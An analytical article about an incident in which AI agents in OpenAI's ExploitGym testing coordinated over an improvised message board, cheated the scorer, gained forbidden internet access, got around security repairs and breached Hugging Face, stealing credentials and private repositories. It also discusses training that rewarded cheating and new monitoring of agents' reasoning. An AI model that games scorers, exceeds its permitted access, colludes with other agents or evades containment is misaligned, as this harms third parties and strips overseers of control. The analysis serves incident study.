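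The behaviour of other agents might be one such influence. One agent wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined it. Agents that tended to follow the group would also have joined quickly, even if most of them wrote about the scorer.

Researchers could test this by running the agents again, telling one group that nobody would read their transcripts and hiding the other agents' messages from a second group. If the stated reason were the real one, far fewer agents in the first group should attack. Neither report describes such a test, and the locked-away model would have been the most important one to include.

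### What OpenAI found in the training

The outside team's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence on this question comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI found cases in which training had rewarded similar behaviour. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, but its tools could not do this, so it took control of the machine and changed the time.

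These rewards also reinforced behavior the trainers would have objected to. As with goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, the reward did not distinguish between doing the task as intended and getting it marked as done. OpenAI reports that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those runs, agents also increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch.

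Agents had been leaving messages for one another during training since May. OpenAI believes that this grew out of training with an official collaboration tool, which taught the models that working with other agents is useful. If so, it might explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer, which the pursuit of a high score does not explain. One agent with a large budget left agreed to end its run early after others urged it to, although it also reasoned that its own chances might already be close to zero.

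OpenAI's explanation is plausible, especially given how reward changes a network. But a rise in cheating during training does not show how much the rewarded cheating contributed to the attack. OpenAI could measure this by training a copy of the model without those rewards and comparing the two, but it reports no such experiment. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to check whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

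In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran the test with the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products. The agents' tendency to break into outside systems fell to less than 1% of its previous level. This is good evidence that the instructions and software around the agents matter a great deal, and OpenAI could obtain it without knowing how the network responds to those instructions.

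### Repairs that need no theory of the network

Much of the incident looks like an ordinary failure of security and test design. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the signals OpenAI missed, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance.

OpenAI's chronology supports this view. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff found the agents' activity after an alert but decided the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents overloaded the internal service they were using for messages, and it went down. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, when the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still did not know the message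 board existed.

The impossible tasks also played a large part. OpenAI's internal tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. ExploitGym's creators estimate that a larger share of the tasks, 30–40%, is impossible. If they are right, models must have got some of the "correct" answers by routes the test did not intend.

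OpenAI could have separated the agents properly, removed the impossible tasks and stopped the test after the first serious alert without understanding the agents' neural networks. That is a strong argument for relying on such measures in this incident, but a weaker one for relying on them in general, because the agents got around one set of repairs. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about on 5 and 6 July, and by 8 July the agents had internet access and a new message board. Similarly, new attacks beat KataGo after its developers repaired it. Stricter isolation would help in a test, but many commercial agents need the internet and shared tools to be useful.

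### Acting before the cause was known

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the internal research model and of models derived from it. The halt was a sensible precaution, since nobody had established which parts of the training were responsible, but it also kept the outside team from experimenting on the model.

The cause still matters for other models. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used material left behind by the earlier agents to break into OpenAI's own systems. That model was in the same family as GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI says its later training stages were different. Outsiders don't know which stage produced the behaviour, so they can't tell how reassuring that difference is.

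OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions during training and testing. When a monitor raises a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, and the system depends on reasoning text, which has already become less informative in GPT-6 Astra.

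Hugging Face had not agreed to any of these risks. The agents downloaded four of its private code repositories and obtained passwords and other credentials for its systems. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The transcripts partly support him. One agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks, though it kept using stolen credentials. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but in about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none tried to.
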